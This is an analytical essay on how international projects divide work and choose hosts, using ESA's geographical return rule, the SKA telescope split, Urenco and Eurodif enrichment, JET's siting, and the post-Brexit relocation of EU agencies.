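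ESA audits companies, paying particular attention to subsidiaries and to firms in countries with too little return. It gives most weight to where the firm adds value. Currency used to help show where work was done, because ESA expected contractors to use the currency of that country. French and German factories now both invoice in euros. After the switch to the euro, ESA had to apply the requirements more strictly, according to its *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*.

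### How the rule shapes a bidding team

A company that wants to lead an ESA project as prime contractor has to consider which countries the work will go to before it has finished the design. Suppose three countries fund 50%, 30% and 20% of a €100 million satellite. A prime contractor in the first country needs to find about €30 million of work for firms in the second and €20 million for firms in the third. If the third country has only one suitable company, which makes antennas, that company will probably get the antenna contract, and it knows this when it sets its price.

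ESA's invitations to bid often narrow the choice further by specifying which nationalities may take part, and a consortium must then draw all its members from those countries. SatNews' *Forrester's Digest* (2024) reported that the rule had frequently forced prime contractors to take subcontractors from a particular country. The 1997 resolution also made industry bear the consequences if the distribution of work shifted during development for reasons other than changes made by ESA. A prime contractor that replaces a failing supplier with a better one in another country may therefore have to bear the consequences of that shift.

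The rule also has some benefits for the teams. A small firm in a small country gets considered by companies that might otherwise never have contacted it, and after one or two projects it may be good enough to win work on merit. ESA's convention calls for such access, stating that members' industries should have the greatest possible opportunity to take part in technologically interesting work. But the convention also requires ESA to use free competitive bidding except where that would be incompatible with its other industrial aims, an exception that leaves considerable scope for geographical return.

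### Why governments pay more

Most of ESA's programmes are optional, so it has to persuade governments to pay for them. A state with 2% of Europe's space industry might be thinking of contributing another €100 million, of which ESA would spend €90 million on contracts. If ESA awarded those contracts by open competition, the state's firms might expect about €1.8 million, whereas under *juste retour* they can expect close to €90 million. This spending supports jobs and expertise at home, which makes the contribution much easier to defend in parliament, although the finance ministry does not get its money back because the firms have to do the work.

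By contrast, a state with a strong industry may lose work under the rule, because its firms might win more than their proportional share in an open contest. It may still prefer the arrangement if smaller members would otherwise leave and stop contributing.

There were some signs of this reasoning at the ministerial meeting in Bremen in November 2025, where members set ESA's funding for three years. The Space Review's *A big win for European space* reported that Canada, which takes part under a cooperation agreement, raised its commitment from €98 million in 2022 to €407.7 million. The president of its space agency said the money would directly benefit Canadian industry. Total commitments reached €22.3 billion, up 31% from 2022, or 17% after inflation, according to ESA (2025).

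Governments had reasons besides the rule to increase their contributions. They were worried about Russia and about depending on the United States, and the package included a new security programme. ESA has always had some form of geographical return, so nobody has seen what its members would pay without it.

### Contracts do not bring control of a site

A member with a coefficient of 1 gets its full share of the work but gains no control over the site where the finished machine stands. ESA's main rockets, Ariane 6 and Vega-C, launch from French Guiana, which is French territory. If France closed the spaceport, an Italian or Swiss firm with its full share of contracts could not reopen it.

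Suppliers also have some power. Russian Soyuz rockets used to launch from French Guiana too, until cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Europe could then no longer use the rocket, even though France still had the launch site. Russia was not an ESA member and its role did not come from *juste retour*, but members that supply a shared facility can have the same kind of power. A host that took over the facility could run short of parts that only the other members make. Suppliers have more power when they provide things that wear out or get used up, such as rockets, than when they provide equipment that runs for years after delivery.

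Governments chose the sites of ESA's own establishments by means other than juste retour. The convention, as published by the United Nations, fixes the headquarters in the Paris area. The main technical centre is at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the spacecraft control centre is at Darmstadt in Germany, and another large centre is at Frascati, near Rome. These three go back to the European Space Research Organisation, one of ESA's predecessors, whose members negotiated a distribution of sites in the 1960s. ESA also has centres in Spain, Belgium and Britain, and trains its astronauts in Cologne.

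The formula counts contracts, so the salaries that ESA's staff spend in Noordwijk do not affect the Dutch coefficient. Hosting is an extra, uncounted benefit, as it was for France at ITER.

ESA still arranges new sites one at a time. At its Bremen meeting, it signed a letter of intent with Poland to examine a centre for security and dual-use (civilian and military) applications, and another with Norway to evaluate an Arctic centre in Tromsø. It also agreed with the Portuguese space agency to develop a hub on Santa Maria in the Azores, including a landing site for its reusable Space Rider vehicle, according to ESA's *Ensuring autonomous access to space for Europe* (2025). Members were negotiating their contributions at the same meeting, but ESA did not present the centres as part of that bargain.

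### The Draghi report and its critics

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published an EU-commissioned report on European competitiveness. It recommended abolishing geographical return in the short term. European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* quotes the report's argument that Europe's rocket programmes had "failed to react to this global technology evolution", partly because of the rule. According to a summary by the financial data site Eulerpool, Draghi complained that countries duplicate one another's capacity and that the money does not go to the most competitive firms.

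Both complaints follow naturally from the rule. If every member must have work in every programme it funds, several will end up making the same kind of component, as Europe and Japan did with ITER's magnets. A formula that starts from contributions will place work with the strongest firm only when that firm happens to be in a country that is owed work.

The decline that worried Draghi is real. Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023, according to *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. But ESA was already applying geographical return in 2008, so the rule can't explain the fall by itself. Draghi's argument must be that the rule was tolerable when rockets changed slowly but became a handicap once SpaceX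 began to reuse them. That is plausible, though American companies also had far more public money and venture capital.

ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, answered that members had confirmed the rule's importance and that there was no question of dropping it. Walther Pelzer, the head of the German space agency, warned that abolition would weaken ESA and "support forces that try to disrupt cooperation and weaken Europe". Their point is that a more efficient agency would be little use if its members stopped funding it, but neither man addresses the complaint about efficiency itself.

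The European Space Policy Institute agreed that the rule needed modernising, but said Draghi had not dealt adequately with the risk of losing national funding. It also argued that having suppliers in many countries makes Europe more resilient. On that view, the duplication has some value, because a second factory can keep producing if something happens to the first.

ESPI also pointed to IRIS², a planned constellation of communications satellites that the EU procured under its own rules. Only one consortium took part and governments applied direct political pressure, which delayed the project and raised its price. This is probably the best argument against simply abolishing juste retour. Governments that can't rely on a formula to bring work home will lobby for it contract by contract, and a large government can lobby harder than a small one.

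France was not persuaded, and at Bremen its space minister, Philippe Baptiste, said of Europe, "It has to give up its pipe dreams, starting with georeturn." Des Dorides and colleagues took a middle position. They credited the rule with holding the members together and raising a great deal of money, but concluded that it now perpetuates fragmentation and should be replaced in stages by selection on merit.

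### The missing cost estimate

There is no agreed measurement of how much geographical return adds to costs or delays. European Spaceflight says that the policy can raise costs and strain timelines, and that critics have pointed to the delays of Ariane 6, but it gives no figure for either. The closest measurement comes from Des Dorides and colleagues, who report that ESA takes about 33 weeks on average to process a procurement contract, compared with 18 at NASA. But the 33 weeks cover ESA's whole procedure, and some of the 15-week difference would surely remain if nationality no longer mattered.

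A proper estimate of the cost of *juste retour* would need two similar spacecraft, one built under the rule and one without it. Commercial satellites from the same manufacturers are a poor comparison because ESA usually orders unusual machines in very small numbers, which would be expensive under any rule. Researchers could also compare the bids ESA received when it restricted nationalities with those it received when it did not. Until someone does this, confident claims about the cost, including the claim that it is small, deserve some suspicion.

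### Fair contribution

ESA's main idea for reform, "fair contribution", keeps each country's contracts in proportion to its payments but changes which is settled first. Under the traditional rule, governments promise money and ESA then looks for work to match it. Under fair contribution, firms compete first and governments then pay according to what their own firms have won. The prime contractor can choose the best suppliers, and each country's coefficient stays near 1 because its contribution is adjusted to match its contracts.

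The idea predates the recent debate, as the 1997 resolution proposed a limited version for optional development programmes. Governments would declare initial contributions, industry would submit binding offers, and each government would then adjust its payment to fit the winning offer, within 80% to 120% of its original figure. The table applies this to a €100 million programme with three invented members.

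| Member | Promised | Work won | Coefficient if payments stay fixed | Adjusted payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €50 million | €58 million | 1.16 | €58 million |
| B | €30 million | €26 million | 0.87 | €26 million |
| C | €20 million | €16 million | 0.80 | €16 million |

The adjustment brings every coefficient to 1 without moving any contracts. Member C was at the very edge of the range. If its firms had been weaker, the 1997 scheme would still have reserved €16 million of work for them.

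Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, said that under the newer version firms would form consortia without geographical constraints and ESA would align contributions with the outcome. ESA already used a similar approach in telecommunications. Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024) reported that ESA would apply the new system first to launch contracts and later to satellite manufacturing.

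The difficulty now falls on finance ministries instead of companies. Member A has to find another €8 million because its firms did well, perhaps in the middle of a budget cycle. The ministers anticipated this in 1997 and asked for procedures that would disturb national budget planning as little as possible. If A refuses, the programme is short of money, since B and C have reduced their payments. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some industry officials doubted governments would accept the system.

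Fair contribution could also change who takes part. A country whose firms win nothing pays nothing, which is financially fair, but it gains no experience and is no more likely to win next time. Over several rounds, the work and funding might become concentrated in the few countries that were strongest at the start, though Draghi would probably regard some of that concentration as a success.

### The European Launcher Challenge

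ESA chose the European Launcher Challenge, a programme to support new private rocket companies, as the trial. In the summer of 2025 ESA preselected five firms: Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg of Germany, PLD Space of Spain, MaiaSpace of France and Orbex of Britain. Governments then decided at the Bremen meeting which firms to fund. ESA had asked for less than €500 million and received more than €900 million.

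In August 2026 ESA signed the first three European Launcher Challenge contracts, worth €543.6 million in total. ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026) lists the amounts and the countries that paid.

| Company | Contract | Main funder | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace (Germany) | €197.8 million | Germany | Austria, Norway |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg (Germany) | €186.9 million | Germany | United Kingdom |
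| PLD Space (Spain) | €158.9 million | Spain | Germany |

Each company's main supporter was its own government. Isar plans to launch from Norway and Rocket Factory Augsburg from Shetland, in the United Kingdom, which probably helps to explain why those two countries helped pay for another country's rockets.

Each contract has two parts, and the money depends on results. One part supports operational launches up to 2030, but only if the company reaches orbit by the end of 2027. The other helps to pay for an improved rocket, which the company must demonstrate by the end of 2028. Parsonson (2026) explains in *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts* that, at Bremen, member states had fixed the sum for each part of each company's contract.

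This last detail makes the Challenge a weak test of fair contribution. In its pure form, a competition determines how much work each country gets, and governments pay accordingly. Here ESA drew up a shortlist, governments committed money to particular firms, and the firms then submitted the full proposals that ESA evaluated. A firm still had to satisfy the evaluators, but it did not have to beat its rivals for money that its government had already set aside for it. Governments therefore never had to pay for a result they had not chosen, which sceptics thought they would refuse to do.

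The trial gave companies more freedom in choosing suppliers and raised an impressive amount of money, but it raised the money by letting governments support their own industries even more directly than the old rule does. It also did little to reduce duplication, since Germany is now the main funder of two small rockets. ESA intended some overlap because it wanted several competing companies, but a method that produces a rocket company for each government willing to pay would be a poor way to buy a single large facility.

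By October 2026 only four companies remained, and Orbex was not among them. MaiaSpace still had no contract, partly because it alone had asked for support through launch contracts instead of technical development. *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* (Parsonson, 2026) reports that Géraldine Naja, ESA's new director of space transportation, said this had complicated the negotiations.

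### What the members have changed

The wider reform has moved slowly. In December 2024 a "Tiger Team" of officials and industry representatives advised ESA to keep geographical return but simplify it by using fewer separate accounts and broader, more flexible programmes. Members were due to vote on a revised policy at the Bremen meeting. ESA announced two resolutions there, one on its general strategy and one on the level of funding for mandatory activities, but did not mention a new rule on geographical return in the announcement.

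ESA's summaries of its 2026 Council meetings do not list one either. In March the Council approved Canada's participation in four more programmes (ESA, 2026), and in June it dealt mainly with appointments and cooperation agreements (ESA, 2026). In October it prepared for a meeting of ministers in Rome on 15 December 2026, which will be mainly about space exploration (ESA, 2026). The practical change so far is the Launcher Challenge.

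## Dividing a facility among several hosts

Compensation and work-sharing both leave the whole facility in one state. If the members divide it, two or more states each host a part, so every bidder gets something and no single state controls the whole facility. However, the members must pay for a second set of roads, power lines, buildings and staff. They also lose some of the savings of a single large plant and must coordinate sites that may be thousands of kilometres apart.

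Some facilities can't be divided. Half of a particle accelerator's ring is useless, and ITER's negotiators could share out only the smaller facilities of the Broader Approach, not the reactor. Technology also limits how far members can divide an enrichment plant. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, each of which enriches the gas so little that a plant needs more than a thousand stages in series. Half the stages would produce uranium that isn't enriched enough for most reactors. A gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, enriches the gas far more in each stage, and operators enlarge a plant by adding groups of machines. Half a centrifuge plant therefore produces roughly half as much uranium, enriched to the same level. This helps explain why Urenco, which uses centrifuges, could build in several countries while Eurodif, which used diffusion, had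 one enormous plant.

### The Square Kilometre Array

The Square Kilometre Array (SKA) is a radio telescope planned as thousands of linked antennas with a total collecting area of about one square kilometre. Combining signals from widely spaced antennas lets astronomers see finer detail than a single dish could show. *Dual site agreed for Square Kilometre Array telescope* (2012), a notice from the Dutch radio astronomy institute ASTRON, gives a target construction cost of €1.5 billion. South Africa and several African partners wanted to host the telescope, as did Australia and New Zealand. South Africa had already begun a smaller telescope, MeerKAT, on its proposed site, and Australia had begun one called ASKAP on its own.

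A committee of twelve outside experts compared the two bids to host the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) telescope. For each of 13 factors, every member divided 20 points between the sites. Scientific and technical factors counted for 75% of the total, and political, legal and working conditions for 25%. Southern Africa won by 10.40 to 9.60 (Moran, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2012, *Report and Recommendation of the SKA Site Advisory Committee (SSAC)*). Its distant antennas were better placed, and a separate cost comparison found that it could supply the telescope's 110 megawatts of electricity much more cheaply. Australia and New Zealand led on all six of the political, legal and working conditions.

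The committee removed extreme votes and reran the scoring, and the result barely changed. It was more sensitive to the weights, which another body had set beforehand. James Moran, the committee's chair, told the telescope's board that the vote would have been a tie if the weights had been 66% and 34%. Fixing the weights before anyone scores the sites is good practice, but it doesn't mean that 75% was the right figure.

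Moran and colleagues had treated the telescope as a single instrument, without considering putting its parts in different places, and told the members which site was better. By then the members also had to worry that the losing bidder might leave, taking its money and its own new telescope with it. Australia and New Zealand disputed the findings, while South Africa insisted that the agreed process should stand. The board declined to reopen the evaluation.

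On 3 April 2012 the members appointed a working group to find a practical way of using both sites and gave it about six weeks. The group did not have to say whether two sites were better than one, but the SKA Organisation's *Report of the SKA Siting Options Working Group* found no scientific advantage in dividing the full telescope and predicted extra costs and risks. The benefit came in the first phase of construction, when the project could incorporate MeerKAT, ASKAP and the infrastructure around them, a combined investment of more than €300 million.

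The group then had to decide how to divide the equipment. The full design had three main kinds: dishes for middle frequencies, fixed antennas for low frequencies, and a more experimental set of fixed antennas for middle frequencies. The group concluded that different kinds could go on different continents, but that splitting any one kind between continents would harm the science. The first phase was a partial exception, because Australia would not accept a division that gave it no new dishes. The group also found that a second set of dishes, with receivers designed to survey large areas of sky quickly, would be useful alongside ASKAP.

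The members adopted this division on 25 May 2012. Scientific American's *Australia and South Africa To Share Square-Kilometer Array Telescope* gave the number of dishes each side would get in the first phase.

| Phase | Southern Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 190 dishes, added to MeerKAT | 60 dishes, added to ASKAP; the low-frequency antennas |
| Second | All further dishes; the mid-frequency fixed antennas | Further low-frequency antennas |

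The five members that had not bid (Canada, China, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) reached the agreement, according to ASTRON. At first, China's astronomers wanted a single site, and Italy preferred one but would accept two if both bidders agreed. In *Square Kilometre Array site decision*, South Africa's science minister, Naledi Pandor, said her government had hoped the members would accept the committee's "unambiguous recommendation", but that it accepted the compromise. The division avoided an outright loser partly by taking a share of the facility from South Africa, which had won the evaluation.

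Splitting the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) between South Africa and Australia appeared to add little to its cost. The SKA Organisation's working group put the extra cost of the first phase at very roughly €21 million to €39 million, or about 8% of its nominal budget, plus €5 million to €7 million a year, mostly for power. In 2009 the project's science committee had expected a second site to add about €200 million. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covered both phases and the working group could not produce a meaningful estimate for the second. But much of the difference arose because by 2012 the two countries had each paid for roads, power and data links for their own telescopes. Members starting with two undeveloped sites would have to pay for all the duplicated infrastructure.

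The agreed shares changed in 2014 and 2015, when managers had to fit the first phase under a cap of €650 million. They cut the new South African dishes from 190 to 133 and the low-frequency stations in Australia from 1,024 to 512, and they deferred all 60 of the Australian dishes. Australia kept a major telescope but lost the dishes it had insisted on. When a project shrinks, managers look for whole instruments to drop, and one that the members added to satisfy a host is an obvious candidate.

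Coordination was also harder than the members had expected. They meant to sign agreements with both hosts by the end of March 2013, but the work took ten years. Meanwhile, each host tried to run its site as independently as it could, and some members feared they were paying for two national telescopes. The working group had foreseen this and proposed a single "SKA Observatory" in charge of both sites. The observatory now has its headquarters in Britain, while a national research body in each host country manages the telescope there. Campbell reported in June 2026 that the South African array would soon start operating (*UCT celebrates tenth birthday of institute focused on processing astronomical data*).

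### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Seizure by the host is a more serious concern for a uranium enrichment plant than for Australia's low-frequency telescope, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make the material for a bomb. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty came into force on 19 July 1971. Its entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, is titled *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* and lists no withdrawal since.

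Urenco, the company that grew out of the treaty, has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. The German plant opened only in 1985, so for well over a decade Germany was an equal partner without a Urenco plant on its soil. This was possible because the treaty gave the partners equal ownership and votes but did not fix the size of their plants. The text, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), gives each country or its chosen company the right to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. It mentions an initial total capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year (the standard measure of how much enrichment a plant can do) but does not divide it among the countries.

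Each of the three governments can veto the location of any major installation, and so can stop a plant that would give another partner too large a share. A Joint Committee, on which each government has one vote, must approve these locations, and all its decisions must be unanimous.

The treaty also provided for a partner that wanted more fuel than the others would pay for. The joint companies had to try to fill every order from customers in the three countries, even if this meant building new capacity. If the companies and the other governments would not put up all the money, the country that wanted the fuel could pay the difference, and the companies then had to fill the order. A partner could get more enrichment without having a larger plant at home. This is neater than a fixed quota, which would have forced the partners to build at the same pace whether or not each had customers.

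The same committee decides whether anyone may transfer centrifuge information, grant a licence or export equipment outside the three countries. No partner may exploit centrifuges commercially on its own. A government with a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and may go ahead alone only if the companies have not accepted within four months. The governments also promised that the companies would not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons.

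Outsiders have had to accept these controls too. In November 2003 the French state company Areva agreed to buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, which makes Urenco's centrifuges. Urenco owned the manufacturer, although Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes the manufacturer as Urenco's owner. Before the sale could be completed, France had to sign an agreement with the three governments, which it did at Cardiff on 12 July 2005. The French foreign minister, Philippe Douste-Blazy, presented it to parliament as the state supervision that the companies' contracts required.

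The committee's vetoes could not stop an employee from copying drawings. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that later helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. Dirk Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear archive Laka, discusses Khan's network in a history of Urenco critical of the company. Three national programmes shared designs and used many suppliers, so a thief had more places to look than if there had been one closed plant.

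A Urenco host that broke the treaty would have a working enrichment plant and could rearrange the centrifuges to produce bomb material. It might struggle to get new machines from the joint manufacturer, but the existing ones can run for many years. The treaty would offer the other partners little protection. It sends unresolved disputes to arbitration, but any partner can block this on security grounds. A government that had seized the plant would surely do so. After the first ten years, a partner may also leave with a year's notice, although its promises about weapons and secrecy continue until the partners agree on new arrangements.

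If one host broke the agreement, the other partners would still have their own plants, as in the strategic balance that American consultants proposed in 1946. They would lose some of their fuel supply and have good reason to be alarmed, but they would not have to ask the offender for uranium. Urenco's hosts have been allies throughout, so they have never had to test this arrangement. One of them, Britain, already had nuclear weapons when Urenco was founded.

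### Eurodif and Iran's share

Eurodif, founded in 1973, enriched uranium at Tricastin in southern France and sold the fuel to the countries that had financed the company. Its foreign partners had no other plant to rely on. Arms Control Today lists Iran among the five founding partners, but according to Bassam al-Tayyara, a journalist in Paris, Iran joined slightly later by buying Sweden's shares.

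*Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an old report on the shareholdings. France held 28%, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company that was 60% French and 40% Iranian. Iran therefore owned 10% of Eurodif (0.40 × 25%), and France's total came to 43% (28% + 0.60 × 25%). The plant was in France, under French law, and only France had the technology, although it did not own a majority of the shares.

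In 1974 the Shah's government also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. The plant began operating in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Iran's new leaders were not interested in nuclear power at first, so they cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Arms Control Today reports that Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran.

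Al-Tayyara says that France refused to supply Iran's revolutionary government, but according to the summary of the French court case *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, the new regime had repudiated the contracts. It would therefore be wrong to say that France simply kept fuel that Iran was trying to collect in 1979. Eurodif and other companies wanted compensation, while Iran wanted its loan back. The companies asked French courts to freeze the repayments France owed Iran, and a court in the host country had to decide whether Iran's immunity as a foreign state prevented this.

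The two governments took more than a decade to settle. Under an agreement that Iran's parliament ratified on 17 May 1987, France repaid $330 million and the dispute over the loan went to international arbitration, according to the oil industry newsletter MEES (*Financial and Banking News*, 1987). A final settlement at the end of 1991 brought Iran's total reimbursement to $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices were by then more than two and a half times their 1974 level, so Iran got back less purchasing power than it had lent.

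By then Iran had changed its mind about nuclear power and demanded enriched uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran kept its indirect 10% of Eurodif, but in an April 2007 briefing reproduced by al-Tayyara, the French foreign ministry said the 1991 agreements gave Iran neither access to the technology nor any right to take enriched uranium. Iran could receive a share of the dividends. Even these were blocked in 2007, because the United Nations had ordered states to freeze the assets of Iran's atomic energy organisation and France would not authorise the transfer.

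Iran's stake thus turned out to be a financial claim, which the host could delay and later sanctions could stop. The same thing happened to two reactors that Iran had ordered from the French company Framatome. After the order was cancelled in April 1979, their components stayed in France and became part of the Gravelines power station, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. Japan's compensation for ITER was safer because much of it was equipment in Japan.

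France had defensible reasons at each stage. Iran had broken the contract first, and few governments would have wanted to send it uranium in 1991. The arrangement also worked well for nonproliferation, because Iran's revolutionary government got no centrifuges, diffusion barriers or uranium from its inherited tenth of Eurodif. But a non-host considering a similar offer will notice that the host decided whether the reasons were good enough. Iran saw this, and when Russia proposed a joint enrichment plant on Russian soil in the 2000s, Iran cited Eurodif as evidence that foreign suppliers were unreliable.

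### Dividing capacity and dividing functions

Both the SKA and Urenco are divided among hosts, but in each case a site can work alone. Urenco's partners have divided its capacity among plants that all do the same job. A host that seized one plant would have a working enrichment company, though a smaller one than Urenco. The SKA's sites do different jobs, but the Australian antennas can observe without the South African dishes. A host that seized either site would still have a first-rate telescope, though it would lose half of the observatory's frequency range.

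Dividing *functions*, in the stricter sense used here, means that no site can produce anything without the others. If a process has three stages, each in a different country, a host that seizes its own stage has expensive equipment but lacks inputs for it or somewhere to send its output. Dividing functions can therefore make seizure pointless, whereas dividing capacity limits how much a host can seize.

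This protection lasts only until the host can replace the missing stages. It is weak if the host can buy them elsewhere or has stockpiled their output, and it disappears if one stage is dangerous by itself. Putting a uranium mine, an enrichment plant and a fuel factory in three countries would give little protection, because the enrichment host would have the one stage that makes bomb material and could probably find uranium elsewhere. The host must also keep depending on the other countries after construction. ITER's members each make parts that the reactor needs, but they will lose most of that leverage once France has the finished machine.

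Division by function also lets each host shut down the whole facility. If one of three essential stages closes, the other members have no working capacity, whereas they would keep two-thirds of it if one of three equal Urenco-style plants closed. A host that would gain little by seizing its site could therefore still gain a lot by threatening to close it.

Ordinary breakdowns cause the same problem. Suppose three sites are each out of action 5% of the time, independently of one another. If the sites divide the capacity, the members have 95% of it on average and lose all of it only 0.0125% of the time (0.05³), or about an hour a year. If the sites divide the functions, the facility runs only when all three sites do, about 86% of the time (0.95³).

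Members can get most of both benefits by building each stage twice and placing the copies so that no host has every stage.

| Host | Stages on its territory |
|---|---|
| X | 1 and 2 |
| Y | 2 and 3 |
| Z | 3 and 1 |

If X seizes its sites, it still lacks stage 3, while Y and Z together have all three stages and can keep operating at a reduced rate. The facility now stops only when two or more hosts are down at once, which happens about 0.7% of the time under the same assumptions. But the members must build six installations instead of three, and any two hosts that conspire can run the process without the third. The arrangement therefore suits three mutual rivals better than two allies and an outsider.

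Neither the SKA nor Urenco needed such an elaborate arrangement. Most facilities also don't divide into stages this neatly, although distributed AI data centres might allow either kind of division. A government that wants a functional division will often have to design the dependence into the facility from the start, and engineers will reasonably object that this makes the facility worse.

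## Choosing a host by vote, lot or bid

If members can't divide a facility or agree on compensation, they need a rule for picking one host. They can vote, draw lots or let the candidates bid, and each method requires some agreement beforehand. To hold a vote, members have to settle who votes, how many votes each gets and what majority is needed. A lottery makes sense only if every member would accept every site in the draw. Bidding requires governments to put a money value on hosting and to have the money to bid.

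The ITER members had agreed to decide by consensus, so a minority could hold out indefinitely. European governments had already faced this problem with an earlier fusion machine.

### The Joint European Torus

The Joint European Torus (JET) is a large tokamak at Culham, near Oxford. Sheffield (1983), in *The Joint European Torus*, gave American officials and researchers a chronology of how it got there. The design team started work in September 1973 and finished the conceptual design in 1975, but ministers did not choose a site until 25 October 1977.

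A committee had compared six sites and rated all of them at least fair on every count, so engineering did not cause the delay. The table gives the committee's initial ratings for the three sites that mattered most in the later argument.

| Site | Electricity | Handling radioactive material | Supporting facilities | Social conditions | Major fusion laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culham (Britain) | very good | fair | good | fair | yes |
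| Garching (West Germany) | good | fair | good | very good | yes |
| Ispra (Italy) | excellent | very good | good | excellent | no |

The European Commission had a research centre at Ispra and proposed to build JET there, but Britain, France and West Germany opposed this. The last column, experience with fusion, was not among the committee's criteria. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels added it, and it eliminated Ispra. Experience was a reasonable requirement, although supporters of a new site could answer that JET's own staff would make a strong team anywhere. But a criterion added after the scores are known will always look to the loser like a way to change the result.

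The British government told Parliament in November 1976 that Ispra had no relevant experience (Hansard, 1976). It also opposed the Commission's suggestion that, if ministers had not agreed by the end of the year, the Commission would choose the site itself on a recommendation by two-thirds of JET's council. A government that might lose under a new rule has good reason to keep its veto, so it is much easier to agree on a voting rule before anyone knows who the candidates are.

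By March 1977 the choice was between Culham and Garching, but some governments would not discuss the site until they had settled how to organise JET (Hansard, 1977). The members agreed on a plan for winding the project down. Heads of government failed to reach a decision in June, as did the foreign ministers in July and September.

In mid-October the foreign ministers finally accepted a compromise on management and staff. In the same week, German commandos with British help freed the passengers of a hijacked Lufthansa aircraft at Mogadishu. Research ministers chose Culham a week later. Sheffield records that they agreed but gives no vote count. He lists the rescue among the events leading to the decision, and German gratitude may well have helped. But it was probably not the only reason, because the compromise on management had also just removed the main excuse for delay.

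Britain did not pay much to host JET. European Community funds covered 80% of the project's costs, the host 10% and the other participating organisations 10%. The host also had to prepare the site at its own expense and take responsibility for dismantling the machine. Construction began in June 1978, and JET started on schedule five years later.

Sheffield concluded from the affair that a site needs only to meet the minimum requirements, after which "the best site is the site chosen". Sheffield also advised members to set up a clear decision-making system at the start, use a carefully designed majority and avoid vetoes. JET's council adopted such a system once the site was settled. Its decisions needed 26 weighted votes, with five votes each for large members such as France and Italy and one each for Ireland and Luxembourg.

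The advice suits a laboratory, where two adequate sites are interchangeable for most members. It would be harder to follow for an enrichment plant, because a government that fears what a particular host might do will most want the veto in the case where Sheffield would remove it.

### Two agencies leave London

When Britain decided to leave the European Union, the EU had to move two agencies out of London. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines and had about 900 staff. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for bank supervision, was much smaller. Nineteen cities were candidates to host the EMA and eight to host the EBA. The other 27 members had less than two years before Britain's expected departure, so they designed a procedure that could not end in deadlock.

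They set it out in the Council of the EU's *Procedure leading up to a decision on the relocation* (2017). The members promised beforehand to respect the outcome. The Commission assessed every offer against six criteria, including transport, schools and a fair geographical spread, but gave the criteria no weights and did not rank the cities. Each government then voted in secret, in up to three rounds:

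1. Each government gave three points to its favourite offer, two to its second choice and one to its third. An offer won at once if 14 governments put it first. Otherwise the three offers with the most points went through.
2. Each government had one vote, and 14 votes won. If no offer reached 14, the top two went through.
3. Each government again had one vote, and the offer with more votes won. If they tied, the minister in the chair drew lots.

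The points gave some weight to second choices. An offer that 20 governments ranked second would get 40 points, one more than an offer that 13 governments ranked first. Governments also had to use all six points, so none could support only its own city. The country that won the EMA could not also win the EBA, which left the EBA for another country.

On 20 November 2017 Milan, Amsterdam and Copenhagen led the first round of voting to host the European Medicines Agency, and Copenhagen was eliminated in the second, according to Agence Europe's *Amsterdam inherits European Medicines Agency and Paris gets European Banking Authority*. Slovakia, one of the 27 voters, then abstained in protest that no eastern city had advanced, which made a tie possible. Milan and Amsterdam received 13 votes each, and Amsterdam won the drawing of lots.

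The EBA vote ended similarly. Dublin came within one vote of a majority in the second round, but Paris tied with it in the third and won the drawing of lots. Italy's Europe minister, Sandro Gozi, compared Milan's defeat to "losing a final on penalties" (Baczynska and Macdonald, *Amsterdam, Paris win post-Brexit EU agencies*).

The procedure produced two hosts in one day, whereas choosing a host for JET had taken more than two years. The eastern members had relied on the criterion of geographical spread, but they won nothing. The criterion carried no set weight and the ballot was secret, so no government was bound to follow it. Teffer reported before the vote that the officials running it planned to destroy the ballot papers afterwards. Secrecy made it harder for a powerful government to punish those who voted against it, but it also meant that Italy could never find out whether a promised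 vote had gone elsewhere.

Drawing lots is easier to defend at the end of a vote than at the start. By the third round, each finalist had the support of about half the members, so the draw could not choose a city that almost nobody wanted. A draw among all 19 candidates would have been quicker and equally impartial, but governments would have had to accept any of the 19 as the host, even though the agency's staff were threatening to resign rather than move to an unattractive city.

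### The court cases

Italy had promised to respect the outcome, but Italy and the city of Milan both went to court. The European Parliament also objected to how governments chose seats, and it brought a case over their decision to put another agency, the European Labour Authority, in Bratislava. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed the challenges on 14 July 2022 (Agence Europe, *CJEU rejects appeals challenging decisions to locate EMA’s seat in Amsterdam*), more than four and a half years after the draw.

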